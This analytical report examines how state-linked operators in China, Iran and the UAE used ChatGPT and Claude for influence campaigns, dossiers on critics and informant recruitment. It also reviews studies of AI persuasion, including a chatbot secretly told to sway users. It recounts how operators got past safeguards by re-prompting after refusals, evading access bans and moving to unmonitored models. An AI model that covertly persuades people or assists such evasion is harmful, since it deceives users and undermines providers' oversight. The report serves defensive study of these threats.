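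*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that Russia's Internet Research Agency, with a team of 400, produced almost 1,000 items a week around the 2016 American election. DC Weekly averaged about 650 articles a week over the eight months. The comparison is rough because the site took nearly all its material from other outlets and nobody outside knows how many people ran it.

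Wack and colleagues tested whether the site's articles got worse when it switched to AI and began publishing more of them. They showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten published after. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was small enough to be chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. So the switch to AI didn't noticeably change how persuasive the propaganda was.

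The paper also argues that the site covered a wider range of topics after the switch. Its main statistic measures how many topics each article mixes, which isn't quite the same as variety across the site. The change in sources is better evidence. Before the switch, the site relied heavily on a few partisan outlets that already had the right slant. With a model to add the slant, it could take articles from Fox News and translate Russian state media.

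The study is a before-and-after comparison of one site, and the operators may have changed other things that September, such as their staff or budget. It also covers what AI did for the site's ordinary articles, which the researchers think served mainly as a backdrop. The site existed to plant invented stories. One of them, which members of the US Congress repeated, claimed that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. The study doesn't show that AI wrote that story. AI probably helped mainly by making the site look like a real newspaper.

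Faked pictures and video get more public attention than rewritten articles, perhaps more than they deserve. A separate interview study, also called *Generative Propaganda*, found that political consultants and influencers in India often made their use of AI obvious, partly to avoid legal trouble, and wanted to persuade people more than to deceive them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent work in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text. These findings don't rule out serious damage from a single well-timed fake.

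### Coordinated personas

People tend to believe claims they have heard several times, and they notice what others around them seem to think. Many personas could therefore influence people in ways that one very persuasive persona can't. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* starts from this effect. Older campaigns had many accounts post an identical message, and AI could reword the message for each account.

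Most evidence on whether AI personas can work together comes from simulations. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), one group of AI agents promoted a hashtag on a simulated social network while other agents played ordinary users. Promoters given only minimal information about their teammates coordinated almost as strongly as those that discussed strategy together. If real systems behave the same way, personas could coordinate without discussing a plan, so a provider that searches an account's conversations for a plan may not find one.

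Coordination alone doesn't prove much, however. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites evidence that AI agents reproduce patterns found in real campaigns, but notes that genuine movements produce coordinated patterns too. The simulated audience is a bigger problem. The hashtag spread among AI agents, and how one model responds to another is weak evidence of how a person would respond to either. Testing this on real communities would mean deceiving people who never agreed to take part, which helps explain why evidence from real audiences is scarce.

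Forecasts go much further than these results. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) describes swarms of AI agents that keep the same identities over time, coordinate, adapt to responses and need little human supervision. One operator might run thousands of these agents. The swarms might test millions of small variations of a message, create a false impression that most people agree, harass critics into silence, and fill the web with text that later models are trained on.

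Much of this resembles what Chinese military authors hope to build, and the parts about memory and coordination seem technically plausible. But the paper is a prediction by researchers, and it describes its own routes to harm as "conditional claims that may materialize". It also usefully warns against assuming that activity equals effect. In the Internet Research Agency's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could remove the cost and speed limits that held that operation back. It could, but a swarm that reached the same 1% of users would still be limited by its narrow audience.

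DiResta (2026) similarly argues in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it is still unclear whether those campaigns change public opinion.

### When nobody has agreed to talk

The hardest part of an operator's job is getting a target to start a conversation about a chosen political topic and stay in it for several minutes. Participants in survey experiments do this because they are paid. In Lin's experiments, they also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia.

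Suppose an operation messages 100,000 people and 1% of them have a full conversation with it (both numbers are invented). If each of those 1,000 people moves 10 points, the average shift across all 100,000 is 0.1 points. If 40% of the effect remains after a month, the average falls to 0.04 points. Making the model twice as persuasive would double both averages, but so would getting another 1% to have a full conversation, which may be easier.

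Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured this gap directly in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. A second group used a normal chatbot. A third group did the same, then had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

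The open conversation shifted people's views by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point on a five-point scale. Eight weeks of secret persuasion shifted them by 0.034, roughly a tenth as much and barely distinguishable from zero. On a hypothetical ballot about a monthly payment of $1,500, the estimated shift was 21 percentage points for the open conversation and 1 point for the secret campaign, though the 1-point shift could easily be due to chance.

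Most of the time, basic income did not come up. The researchers had picked it because it connects to jobs and money, which people ask chatbots about. But after five weeks only a third of the group had seen it mentioned, so the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to the app. By the end, 40% had still never seen it. Among those who had, the estimated effect was only 0.068, perhaps because a passing remark in a conversation about something else is much weaker than a real argument. Users were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

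This experiment closely matches the Chinese and Russian fear of foreign models that quietly pass on their makers' values. Velez and colleagues deliberately tried to produce a similar effect on one issue where opinions should be easy to change, and had very little success. They didn't test a model that leans the same way on hundreds of subjects for ten years, which is closer to what the Russian writers on "mental war" worry about. Their instructions were also deliberately restrained, and participants knew they were in a study.

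The survey experiments match ordinary influence operations less closely, because an operator rarely controls the chatbot his targets use. He has fake accounts and has to get people to read what they post. The people who impersonated a real Iranian activist on Telegram avoided this problem by writing to contacts who already trusted him and had reason to answer. Hackenburg and colleagues studied only strangers, and they note that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. The survey experiments may therefore underestimate the danger of this kind of operation.

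### Misleading a military staff

None of these experiments measured the effect that reflexive control seeks, which is to influence a commander who has a decision to make. It has to change where he thinks the enemy is, rather than his opinion of the government's tax policy. He has other sources, colleagues who may disagree with him and some training in deception. A chatbot that shifts the average Briton's opinion on rail policy by 10 points might have no effect on an intelligence officer who can check a satellite image.

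Other differences favour the attacker. A campaign aimed at voters has to persuade many people and keep them persuaded until election day, so it matters that most of AI's effect disappears within months. A false report to a headquarters only needs to be believed until the troops have left, and by very few people, possibly one. Such an attack can be worth trying even if it fails 99 times, so averages across thousands of volunteers are a poor guide to it.

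In the earlier example of the commander with one reserve force, the attacker needed a model of the opponent. An AI system might build one from years of speeches, exercises and past decisions. The persuasion experiments can't settle whether that model would be good enough to rely on, because each participant told the AI their opinion, so the AI didn't have to infer it.

These studies also don't test the complete Chinese cycle. Individual parts have some support, since models write persuasively and a system that learns from honest feedback gets better at it. But in the experiments the researchers supplied the audience, the topic and accurate measurements. A real operation would have to find its audience, hold its attention, infer its opinions from public behaviour and work out whether they had changed, and errors at each step would carry over into the next. A fair trial of the military version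 would need exercises, run with and without AI on the attacking side, in which officers have agreed to be deceived at some point. NATO's research on simulators for information operations could support a similar trial.

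## Chinese operators' use of ChatGPT and Claude

OpenAI and Anthropic have both caught people in China using their models to monitor, smear or recruit others, apparently while working for the police, the intelligence service or their contractors. Neither company has reported a Chinese military unit running an influence operation with its models. The cases are therefore better evidence of how Chinese operators use AI than of whether the PLA has acted on its ideas about cognitive domain operations.

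### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user asked for help discrediting Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. She became prime minister later that month. OpenAI links the user to Chinese law enforcement but doesn't explain how.

The user already had a six-part plan. Operators would post negative comments about Takaichi, attack her stance on immigration (partly through emails from invented foreign residents), and stir up complaints about the cost of living. They would also accuse her of far-right leanings, encourage anger at American tariffs to distract from relations with China, and post positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused to advise on any of this, and the user stopped asking.

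At the end of October the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign and asked ChatGPT to polish it. The report covered five of the six topics, leaving out Inner Mongolia. The operators had apparently gone ahead with nearly the same plan within about two weeks, so the refusal seems to have hindered them very little. OpenAI doesn't say which model they used instead, if any.

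The status report named a hashtag the operators had launched, which roughly meant "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI's investigators searched for this unusual phrase and found it on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese art-sharing site, in posts from late October onwards. It appeared next to memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right connections. In November, accounts posting the same memes began using a more idiomatic Japanese version of the phrase. One YouTube channel had posted the same video under both versions, so the operators had probably noticed their mistake and corrected it. They could have used a good language model to catch the awkward wording before launch.

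Almost nobody saw the campaign. By November 28, no copy of the YouTube video had more than four views. The most popular meme on Pixiv had 108, and the tweets typically had no likes or replies. OpenAI probably missed some of the activity, because the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days. Those removals also suggest that the campaign was going badly.

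Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, called the allegations groundless, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI Reports Chinese Official Tried to Attack Takaichi* (2026).

### What the status reports claimed

The attack on Takaichi was a small part of what the user called "cyber special operations", meaning covert influence operations and harassment against the Communist Party's critics in China and abroad. The user mostly had ChatGPT edit regular reports on this work. The case is so informative because the user treated ChatGPT "like a diary", as Lyngaas writes in *A Chinese official's use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation*.

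According to one report, 300 operators were at work in the user's province, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The reports also referred to thousands of accounts, more than 300 foreign platforms and over 100 tactics, sorted by theme. OpenAI reasonably inferred that the programme employs at least hundreds of people across China, but it based this on one user's documents.

OpenAI searched the internet for traces of what the user described, with mixed results.

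| What the user claimed | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Operators launched a hashtag campaign against Takaichi | The rare hashtag, on accounts mostly created in late October 2025 |
| They built a website publishing personal details of over 20 dissidents | A site with the name the user gave, which OpenAI had already tied to a Chinese operation in 2024 |
| They spread false news that the dissident Jie Lijian had died | Voice of America's 2023 report on fake obituaries and gravestones, and an X account posting one |
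| They copied the dissident Hui Bo's account and got the real one restricted | Lookalike accounts, and a restriction on the real one; no proof of what caused it |
| They posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident | No confirmation |
| 300 people worked on this in one province | No confirmation |
| Teams experimented with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 | No confirmation |

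The matches show that somebody carried out several of these campaigns. They are weaker evidence that the user's colleagues did, because a well-informed outsider could have read about the false obituaries in the press. An outsider is much less likely to have known about the Takaichi hashtag, which had only just begun to circulate when the user named it.

Independent evidence also implicates the Chinese police. In 2023 Meta attributed Spamouflage, a long-running network of fake accounts, to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. The website of dissidents' details had appeared in that network. Also in 2023, the US Department of Justice accused Chinese police officers of using fake accounts to harass critics living in America.

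The staffing numbers deserve more suspicion, because people who write status reports want to look busy to their superiors. But some of the figures are unflattering, which makes them less likely to have been invented to impress a boss. In one report, the user wrote that the unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of those posts (under 0.3%) had received more than 300 shares or comments.

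The figures OpenAI quotes also count only posts and reactions. Chen's team in Wuhan recommended checking whether people had changed their minds, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that this unit tried to do so.

View counts are a poor measure of the harassment's effects, though, because a fake obituary can frighten the person it names even if hardly anyone else reads it. The user claimed that some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up entirely. The user also described online abuse and pressure on dissidents' families. OpenAI couldn't check most of these claims but warned readers to take them seriously. Hui Bo and two other prominent targets still had active accounts at the end of November 2025.

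Ben Nimmo, who devised the Breakout Scale and now investigates influence operations for OpenAI, told reporters that the case "revealed a lot about China's strategy" (Axios, *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says*, 2026). That seems right, at least about the police. The reports treat online smears, visits by plain-clothes officers and false accusations to employers as parts of the same job. A threat report based only on fake posts would have missed most of that.

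### Data centres, tariffs and cartoons

Four months later, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two more groups of accounts that the company had banned. Both probably operated from China, which OpenAI doesn't serve, and both wrote their prompts in the simplified characters used on the mainland.

OpenAI named the first group "Data Center Bandwagon". Its members posed as Americans and asked ChatGPT for short comments and comic strips about AI data centres raising household electricity bills. Accounts on X that were probably fake posted these alongside links to genuine news stories about capacity auctions, in which power companies bid to guarantee supply during peak demand. Local papers were already covering the issue, so the operators did not need to invent a story.

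The operators also tried to reach Chinese people living abroad. They asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at Li Ying, a dissident known as "Teacher Li" who posts protest footage and censored news, but it refused. Operators posing as Chinese students, mothers and workers in the United States also sent messages encouraging a former Chinese police officer with a YouTube channel to talk about America's failures. If he had agreed, a real person would have made their argument to his own viewers.

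OpenAI thinks these operators were probably on the social media team of a private Chinese technology company working for provincial government clients. If so, part of the work is outsourced, which makes it harder to tell which official wanted it or whether anyone senior knew.

The second group, "Tech and Tariffs", produced comments and cartoons accusing the United States of trying to dominate technology. The operators specified that the cartoons should show President Trump and leave out Xi Jinping. This is a small example of the political caution that Beauchamp-Mustafaga expected from Chinese operators using generative AI, and one line in a prompt seems to have been enough to achieve it.

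There is less evidence about who these people were, and OpenAI could not identify their institution. They asked for risk assessments of protests, petitioners and traffic enforcement, which are normal concerns for Chinese police. One called his accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for accounts that flood a discussion. They also asked for the design of a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" and send alerts. ChatGPT gave them about 500 words of general advice on storing data but did not explain how to collect it.

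Likely fake X accounts, which OpenAI thinks belonged to the same network, falsely claimed that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data. OpenAI found no sign that its models had written the posts. It compares the episode to a 2022 campaign in which Spamouflage attacked Western rare earth companies that competed with Chinese ones. The comparison is plausible, though OpenAI is judging an attack on itself.

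OpenAI saw little genuine engagement with either campaign. It rated "Tech and Tariffs" as Category One, the lowest level on the Breakout Scale, and gave the data centre campaign no rating. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) also concluded that the campaigns don't appear to have been effective.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in this case because it depends on data centres and would benefit if the public associated complaints about them with Beijing. Its report does acknowledge that the operators were exploiting concerns Americans already had, and it calls the debate legitimate. A few fake accounts that nobody read are not evidence about whether data centres raise electricity bills.

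It's a little odd that these operators used an American model, given how much the status reports in the Takaichi case emphasised Chinese models running on local machines. OpenAI says it doesn't know why they chose one. They may have wanted better English or better pictures, or perhaps the people doing this work use whatever tool they like best.

### Recruiting informants in Syria

None of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report came from China. The report classifies most of its Chinese cases as surveillance, although the distinction between surveillance and influence operations is unclear, and the most serious case involved both.

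An operator in China, whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-14010, wanted information about Uyghur fighters who had joined the new Syrian army. The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang in western China, and Beijing classes the fighters' units as terrorists. The operator did not speak Arabic. He planned to find people in Syria who might have access to the units and pay them to report on the fighters.

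The operator gathered messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels without Claude's help, then used Claude to turn them into structured records in Chinese. These included profiles of people who might be easier to recruit because of money problems, separation from their families or lost faith in the cause. He also picked out people with relatives still in Xinjiang. Anthropic points out that using relatives as leverage only works with the help of the security services there.

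Claude then planned an approach over several days, drafted messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. The operator also had it play an Arabic-speaking expert who checked whether the messages sounded right. Claude refused some requests, including help with covert interrogation and with creating fake personas in large numbers. Anthropic describes live conversations with targets but does not report that anyone agreed to become an informant.

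The same operator planned a campaign against journalists in the Uyghur diaspora, using bots and coordinated complaints to platforms. Anthropic believes, with low confidence, that he was a contractor for Chinese state security. He was also drafting bids to sell surveillance platforms to government clients, which fits a contractor better than an intelligence officer.

This case is more worrying than the Takaichi campaign, even though it involved far fewer people. Chinese operators already produced tens of thousands of posts that nobody read, but they had few people who could hold a convincing conversation in Syrian Arabic and knew what Chinese intelligence wanted to hear. Claude supplied much of that skill and knowledge.

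### One office, and a manual

Another group of accounts compiled files on religious leaders. The subjects included Catholic cardinals across Asia, the leadership of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, the Tibetan administration in exile and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Each file had a section for scandals and one for *zhuashou*, literally a handle to grab, meaning something officials could use to pressure the person. One user said they were an information security officer for the Chinese state.

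Anthropic writes that this unit once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office producing thousands of investigations a month with AI. That would be a large reduction in labor, but Anthropic gives no staff numbers from before or after and doesn't say how good the investigations are. The users told Claude to write from "China's standpoint" and to fill in a section on scandals for every target. A model given those instructions will tend to report something even when there is little to find, a problem similar to the AI sycophancy that *PLA Daily* has warned about.

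Three more accounts belonged to people doing "stability maintenance", the Party's term for suppressing unrest. A city's cyber police unit automated its daily reports on sensitive incidents. Someone connected with a police academy asked for a weekly report, which Claude refused to write at first but produced after further prompting. The report named ten private citizens for measures such as coercive questioning and close monitoring. Anthropic admits that its safeguards worked unevenly across these cases.

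The third account belonged to a local state security bureau, which had Claude write daily briefings on dissidents and human rights groups overseas. The bureau asked for the gathering point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and for the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey. It then described its method in an internal manual, which included a prompt telling Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the state.

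The manual is better evidence that a Chinese security body has adopted AI than journal articles about AI's promise, because institutions don't usually write manuals for things they are only trying out. However, it covers only one local bureau. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, is quoted in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* as saying that such users are "automating parts of the job". He thinks AI has made the work cheaper without changing much about whom governments target. The list of targets supports his view, since Chinese security agencies have been watching Tibetans, Uyghurs and Falun Gong for decades.

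### How much this says about the military

The PLA has a separate chain of command from the police and the Ministry of State Security, so a police officer who harasses a dissident on X isn't following military doctrine. Most of the targets in these cases would also interest the police but not the military.

The Takaichi campaign is an exception. Takaichi was a foreign politician about to lead a country with a powerful navy. In November, accounts using the hashtag attacked her for suggesting that Japan could offer military help if China attacked Taiwan. Weakening such a leader at home is what military authors mean by cognitive domain operations in peacetime. But the police appear to have started the campaign because of her remarks about Inner Mongolia, and OpenAI found nothing to suggest that the military was involved.

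The Syrian case resembles military theory in its method. Profiles based on debt, loneliness and disillusionment are very close to the "user portraits" that Chen's team wanted. But intelligence officers were looking for indebted and lonely people long before researchers in Wuhan wrote about algorithms, so the similarity probably comes from the task itself.

In another of Anthropic's Chinese surveillance cases, an operator used Claude to process 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day, score them for political sensitivity and rewrite them as government briefings. Some briefings recommended action in the language of the "three warfares", the PLA's older framework for influence. Anthropic thinks, with medium confidence, that the operator was a contractor for government clients, probably in state security or in the Party's propaganda and united front bodies (the united front co-opts or pressures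 groups outside the Party). The term "three warfares" is about two decades old and well known, so its use here shows that the idea has spread beyond the army, but it doesn't show that the army gave any orders.

Anthropic found users with military connections, but they were working on weapons. One had links to several Chinese research institutions, including the PLA's Academy of Military Science, which has also published on cognitive domain operations. He used Claude to build software for jamming radars and suppressing air defences, and partway through he changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. So researchers close to the PLA use American models despite the ban on access from China. That makes the lack of a military influence case only slightly more meaningful, because a handful of detected users is weak evidence about the rest.

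The suppliers may be a more important connection. A company that runs fake American accounts for a provincial government could sell the same service to a military office, and Probasco and colleagues think the PLA worded its procurement notices to attract commercial firms it doesn't normally deal with. No published case shows one firm serving both kinds of client. If a firm did serve both, and OpenAI had caught the firm's staff working for the police, we could infer quite a lot about what the PLA could buy.

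A military unit might also avoid detection by using models that neither company can monitor. Klein told Axios that some actors move to open-source models when Anthropic's safeguards or bans become too much trouble. The researcher with the jamming software had already connected it to a second model on an internal network, and Anthropic cannot see his prompts to that model.

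## Iranian and Emirati operators who used Claude to run doctrine-based campaigns

In two other campaigns in Anthropic's September 2026 report, the operators named a doctrine and used Claude to turn it into daily work. The link to doctrine is clearer here than in the Chinese cases, where outsiders have to guess whether the operators were applying a military theory. Three Iranian propaganda offices had Claude write manuals, plans and persona systems for what they called a "soft war" or "cognitive warfare" programme. A user linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) kept a doctrine file that gave Claude the same mission across hundreds of sessions.

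Neither the Iranian doctrine nor the Emirati file is military doctrine in the strict sense. Iran's doctrine came from its Supreme Leader, but it is religious and political. The Emirati file was one user's working document. It named senior officials as the intended readers, but that doesn't show that any of them approved it.

### Explanatory jihad

Ali Khamenei introduced "Jihad al-Tabyin", or explanatory jihad, in 2021, according to Shabtab News (2025). The doctrine gives Iranian institutions a religious as well as a strategic duty to produce propaganda. Hayati and Hosein (2026) point out in *The Scope of "Explanation Jihad" in Imam Khamenei's Defense Thoughts* that most Islamic jurists reserve "jihad" for armed attack, so Khamenei was putting argument on a level with fighting. He was Iran's Supreme Leader and commander-in-chief until a strike killed him in the 2026 war, which gives the idea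 far more authority than an article by a Chinese or Russian officer.

Iranian writers usually present explanatory jihad as a defence, as Chinese and Russian authors do with their own doctrines. IRAM Center's *The Strategic Role of Iran’s “Soft War” Narrative* lists cognitive warfare among the hostile acts that Iran says it faces, and defines it as disinformation and psychological operations meant to erode trust in the state. But in a speech summarised by MEMRI, an American group that translates Middle Eastern media, Khamenei also credited explanatory jihad with winning over opinion in allied countries and motivating Iran's proxies to fight.

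Shabtab News, a small outlet with little sympathy for the government, considers the programme a spectacular failure because mass protests broke out in 2022. The protests show that many Iranians weren't persuaded, but nobody knows how many more would have protested without the propaganda. In June 2025, during a 12-day war, the authorities set up a new headquarters for "media and cognitive confrontation", managed by a seminary, a college that trains clerics.

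### Three offices, three accounts

The Iranian users asked Claude for plans to carry out the duty to explain. Anthropic tracks their three accounts together as GTG-34001. The users had disguised their location but kept naming their employers in conversation, and other evidence supported what they said.

| Institution | Work connected with it | Evidence beyond the users' own statements |
|---|---|---|
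| Islamic Culture and Communications Organization (ICCO), under the culture ministry | A nine-part plan for influence abroad; arrangements for the Supreme Leader's funeral | Official ICCO branding on the documents |
| Islamic Propaganda Office of Khorasan Razavi, a province in the north-east | A "cognitive warfare" command room in a seminary in the city of Mashhad | Public sources on the roles of the room's commander and its strategic architect |
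| Bina Cultural Observatory, part of the Islamic Propaganda Organization | Messages in the voice of a spokesman for the Revolutionary Guards (IRGC), Iran's most powerful military force | Account data and public sources pointing to a director-level official |

The branding is weak evidence by itself, since anyone can put an institution's name in a footer, but it is more convincing alongside the users' job titles and the public records. The table also shows how much ordinary office work the users mixed in with the propaganda. Planning a state funeral, for example, is normal government work, and a provider who saw only that request would have no reason to object.

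The Mashhad command room had the most elaborate operation. Its leaders ran a "content factory" called Manjanegh, meaning catapult, with dozens of activists in several provinces. The activists repackaged public statements by Iran's security services under personas with no visible link to those services. Paid campaigns then spread the material through more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms, some tied to the IRGC.

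Across the three operations, Claude wrote operating manuals, lists of coded projects, early-warning procedures and schedules for amplifying posts. It also turned official intelligence bulletins into material for particular audiences in six languages, including Urdu, Malay and Spanish, and the operators planned to expand to 20 languages. Some posts appeared to come from foreign writers, and some hashtag campaigns from ordinary citizens. The ICCO user wrote that Iran's cultural attachés should be the director of these stories, "not the narrator".

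During a campaign about the 2026 war, the network attributed false claims to CSIS, Brookings and RAND, three well-known American research institutions. This is an easy way to reach people who distrust Tehran. A reader who would dismiss an Iranian general's claim about American losses might believe it if it seemed to come from RAND, and few readers would check RAND's website. The Bina user's messages in the name of an IRGC spokesman relied on official Iranian authority instead. Anthropic counts these messages as impersonation, though a state official who drafts words for a state spokesman may be ghostwriting, as press officers do.

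The network's attacks on the Bahá'í, a persecuted religious minority, are harder to excuse, and so are the target databases it built, which named international officials and Iranian opposition figures.

Anthropic rated the campaign Category Three on the Breakout Scale because the content appeared on several platforms, but the rating sounds more impressive than the evidence behind it. Most of the spread Anthropic describes was through channels sympathetic to the IRGC on Eitaa, an Iranian messaging service with a Persian-speaking audience. There is much less evidence that the plan for 20 languages won many readers abroad.

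Anthropic also thinks this planning would otherwise have needed a fully staffed programme office. That is plausible for writing the documents, but the Mashhad operation still used dozens of people to put material out, and it isn't clear how closely any of them followed the manuals.

### What AI changed for Iran

Two months before Anthropic published these cases, Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) found that AI had made Iran's existing methods faster and larger in scale but had not changed the strategy behind them. That strategy is to make up for military and economic weakness with cheap pressure that Iran can deny. Anthropic's cases fit this finding well. The report covers January to June 2026, when Iran crushed mass protests and then fought the United States and Israel. AI helped most with propaganda, and Recorded Future could not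 confirm that Iran had used it on the battlefield.

Storm-2035, a network of fake accounts that had been promoting Scottish independence and other causes, switched to defending the Iranian government within 24 hours of the first American and Israeli strikes on February 28. Explosive Media, another group, made a series of Lego-style videos mocking President Trump. Its representative said that AI lets it make a two-minute video in about a day, and told the BBC that the Iranian government is a customer.

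The Anthropic cases also support this conclusion. Khamenei announced explanatory jihad more than a year before ChatGPT was released, and the ministry and the propaganda offices already existed. Operators used Claude for paperwork and translations in a programme that Iran had already decided on.

*Inside Iran's Information War on the US*, a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, argues that Iran has combined generative AI, memes and state direction into a "coherent, real-time information warfare doctrine". Iran did produce a lot of material very quickly, but Recorded Future found no proof that the state itself made the most popular videos. It thinks it more likely that officials hire or co-opt private groups. If the government buys videos from a group that calls itself independent and student-run, their popularity may reflect that group's skill rather than a new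 state doctrine.

Recorded Future also goes a little too far when it writes that AI "almost certainly" made Iranian operations more effective. Its evidence on influence is mostly about output and views, and Iran's long internet blackouts hid much of what happened inside the country. According to an Institute for Strategic Dialogue analysis that Recorded Future cites, Iranian diplomatic accounts drew nearly a billion views in 50 days with AI-generated memes and other provocative posts. Posts from these openly Iranian accounts seem to have spread much further than anything Anthropic found coming out of the command room in Mashhad.

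### One user, five lines of work

The second campaign, GTG-84002, mainly targeted the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement founded in Egypt in 1928. It also dealt with Sudan, where the army has been fighting a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), since April 2023. Al-Monitor's *Anthropic says UAE-linked AI op targeted UN experts over Sudan* (2026) reports that UN experts and others have accused the UAE of supporting the RSF, which the UAE denies.

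A single user ran the campaign through an AI persona named "Deadshot" on a private platform. The persona's setup included a master doctrine file, which described the mission as "a coordinated transatlantic and regional operation to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally". The user gave Claude a topic from the news, and Claude applied the file's political line to it to write intelligence briefs, profiles and speeches. Several of the documents were ready to send directly to senior Emirati officials.

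The work had five parts:

- The user built and managed about 300 fake influencer accounts.
- A front organisation copied the identity of a real Swiss NGO and published human rights reports that the state had written.
- Claude drafted testimony for two people to deliver at the 62nd session of the UN Human Rights Council.
- The user compiled personal files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on prominent journalists.
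- Further dossiers covered UN Special Rapporteurs (independent experts who report to the Council) who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan.

The user also paid for the social media network, though the network's internal reports described "independence" as its greatest strategic asset. On June 4, 2026, accounts on X used the hashtag #SudanIslamists to post nearly identical graphics linking the Sudanese Muslim Brotherhood to regional instability.

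Three hundred accounts is a small number compared with the more than 27,000 fake X accounts that *Enabling Atrocity in the MENA and Sudan* (2026), a University of South Carolina study, found in three networks. Those accounts mostly promoted anti-Islamist views, the RSF and positions aligned with the UAE. Only one of the networks stood out for personas that AI had written or helped to write. According to the study, both sides in Sudan use propaganda, and a shared message doesn't prove that the UAE ran these networks or that Deadshot's accounts belonged to them. But the networks do show that someone could spread this message on X at a large scale without needing Claude for most of it.

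The testimony is the most troubling part. The drafts followed a rule that neither speech could mention the UAE, so the Council would have heard seemingly independent local witnesses deliver material that served one side in the war. In its account of the case, Anthropic writes that it can't confirm that any testimony or dossier reached its intended audience, yet in the same report's summary of trends it lists ghostwritten testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session". The cautious reading is that Claude wrote the speeches, but nobody has publicly shown that the two people gave them. The Council's debates are public, so anyone with the drafts could probably check by comparing them with the recordings.

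Anthropic is also unclear about whose identity the user copied. One passage describes a Swiss organisation, and another describes a Sudanese human rights group whose name was meant to make the testimony more credible. The user may have copied both, but Anthropic doesn't explain how they were related.

Anthropic links the campaign to UAE government officials "with high confidence". The only evidence it describes is that the doctrine file named senior officials as recipients of the work. A contractor hoping for a government client could have written that too, so the attribution must depend largely on evidence that Anthropic has not published. The UAE's history makes the attribution easier to believe. *Infiltrating America* (Michel, 2024), a Human Rights Foundation report, had already accused the country of an unprecedented campaign of political interference in the United States through lobbyists,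 think tanks and universities.

Anthropic also rated this campaign Category Three because it was active on several social media platforms, but could not confirm that it attracted wide public attention or affected policy.

### What a stored doctrine changes

The Iranian offices used Claude to write manuals, which people then had to read, remember and apply. The Emirati user instead gave Claude an existing doctrine and let the model apply it.

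The second arrangement saves more labour. A model normally starts a conversation without any information about a campaign, so an operator has to explain the aim, the audience and the forbidden subjects each time, and two operators will explain them differently. A stored file supplies the same information automatically. That probably helps explain how one person could keep five lines of work consistent, from hashtags to UN speeches.

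It can also coordinate the work of a larger group. In the campaign linked to the exiled Mojahedin, whose members impersonated an Iranian activist on Telegram, one person loaded the movement's founding doctrine into an AI agent's memory as "strategic base data" for the others to reuse. Anthropic notes that with a central setup, the people producing content don't need to coordinate or even know one another. The Mojahedin's supporters still had a committee to approve material and managers to review it.

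A stored doctrine can be wrong, and if the Deadshot file was wrong about what European lawmakers care about, Claude would have repeated the mistake in hundreds of sessions. Chen's team in Wuhan recommended measuring people's responses and adjusting, but Anthropic describes no attempt to do this in either the Iranian or the Emirati campaign.

The file helps a provider detect the campaign. A provider can infer little from a request to summarise a European politician's career by itself, but the purpose is much easier to see when the request arrives with a page of text about dismantling a movement worldwide. Software can also search for text that recurs almost word for word.

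But banning the account does not remove the file. Deadshot's platform belonged to its operator, who could presumably connect it to another model. Something similar has already happened in Mali, where a consultant for the security authorities had used Claude to design a system for intercepting phone communications. The government ended up running its surveillance platform locally with other models, according to Axios.

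### A friendly government on the list

Iran and the UAE were on opposite sides of the 2026 war. By early March, the UAE had reported shooting down hundreds of Iranian drones. Yet Iranian and Emirati operators wanted much the same things from Claude, including voices that seemed independent, files on critics and polished documents for senior officials.

Rules based on nationality would have handled the two campaigns very differently and neither of them well. Anthropic already blocked access from Iran, and the Iranian users got in anyway. A rule that gave users from America's partners the benefit of the doubt would have favoured Deadshot, even though it was compiling files on elected members of the European Parliament, many of them from countries allied with the United States. What gave both campaigns away was conduct, such as hiding the sponsor and borrowing other organisations' names. (Whether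 an allied government should get different terms when it asks openly, under a contract, is a separate question.)

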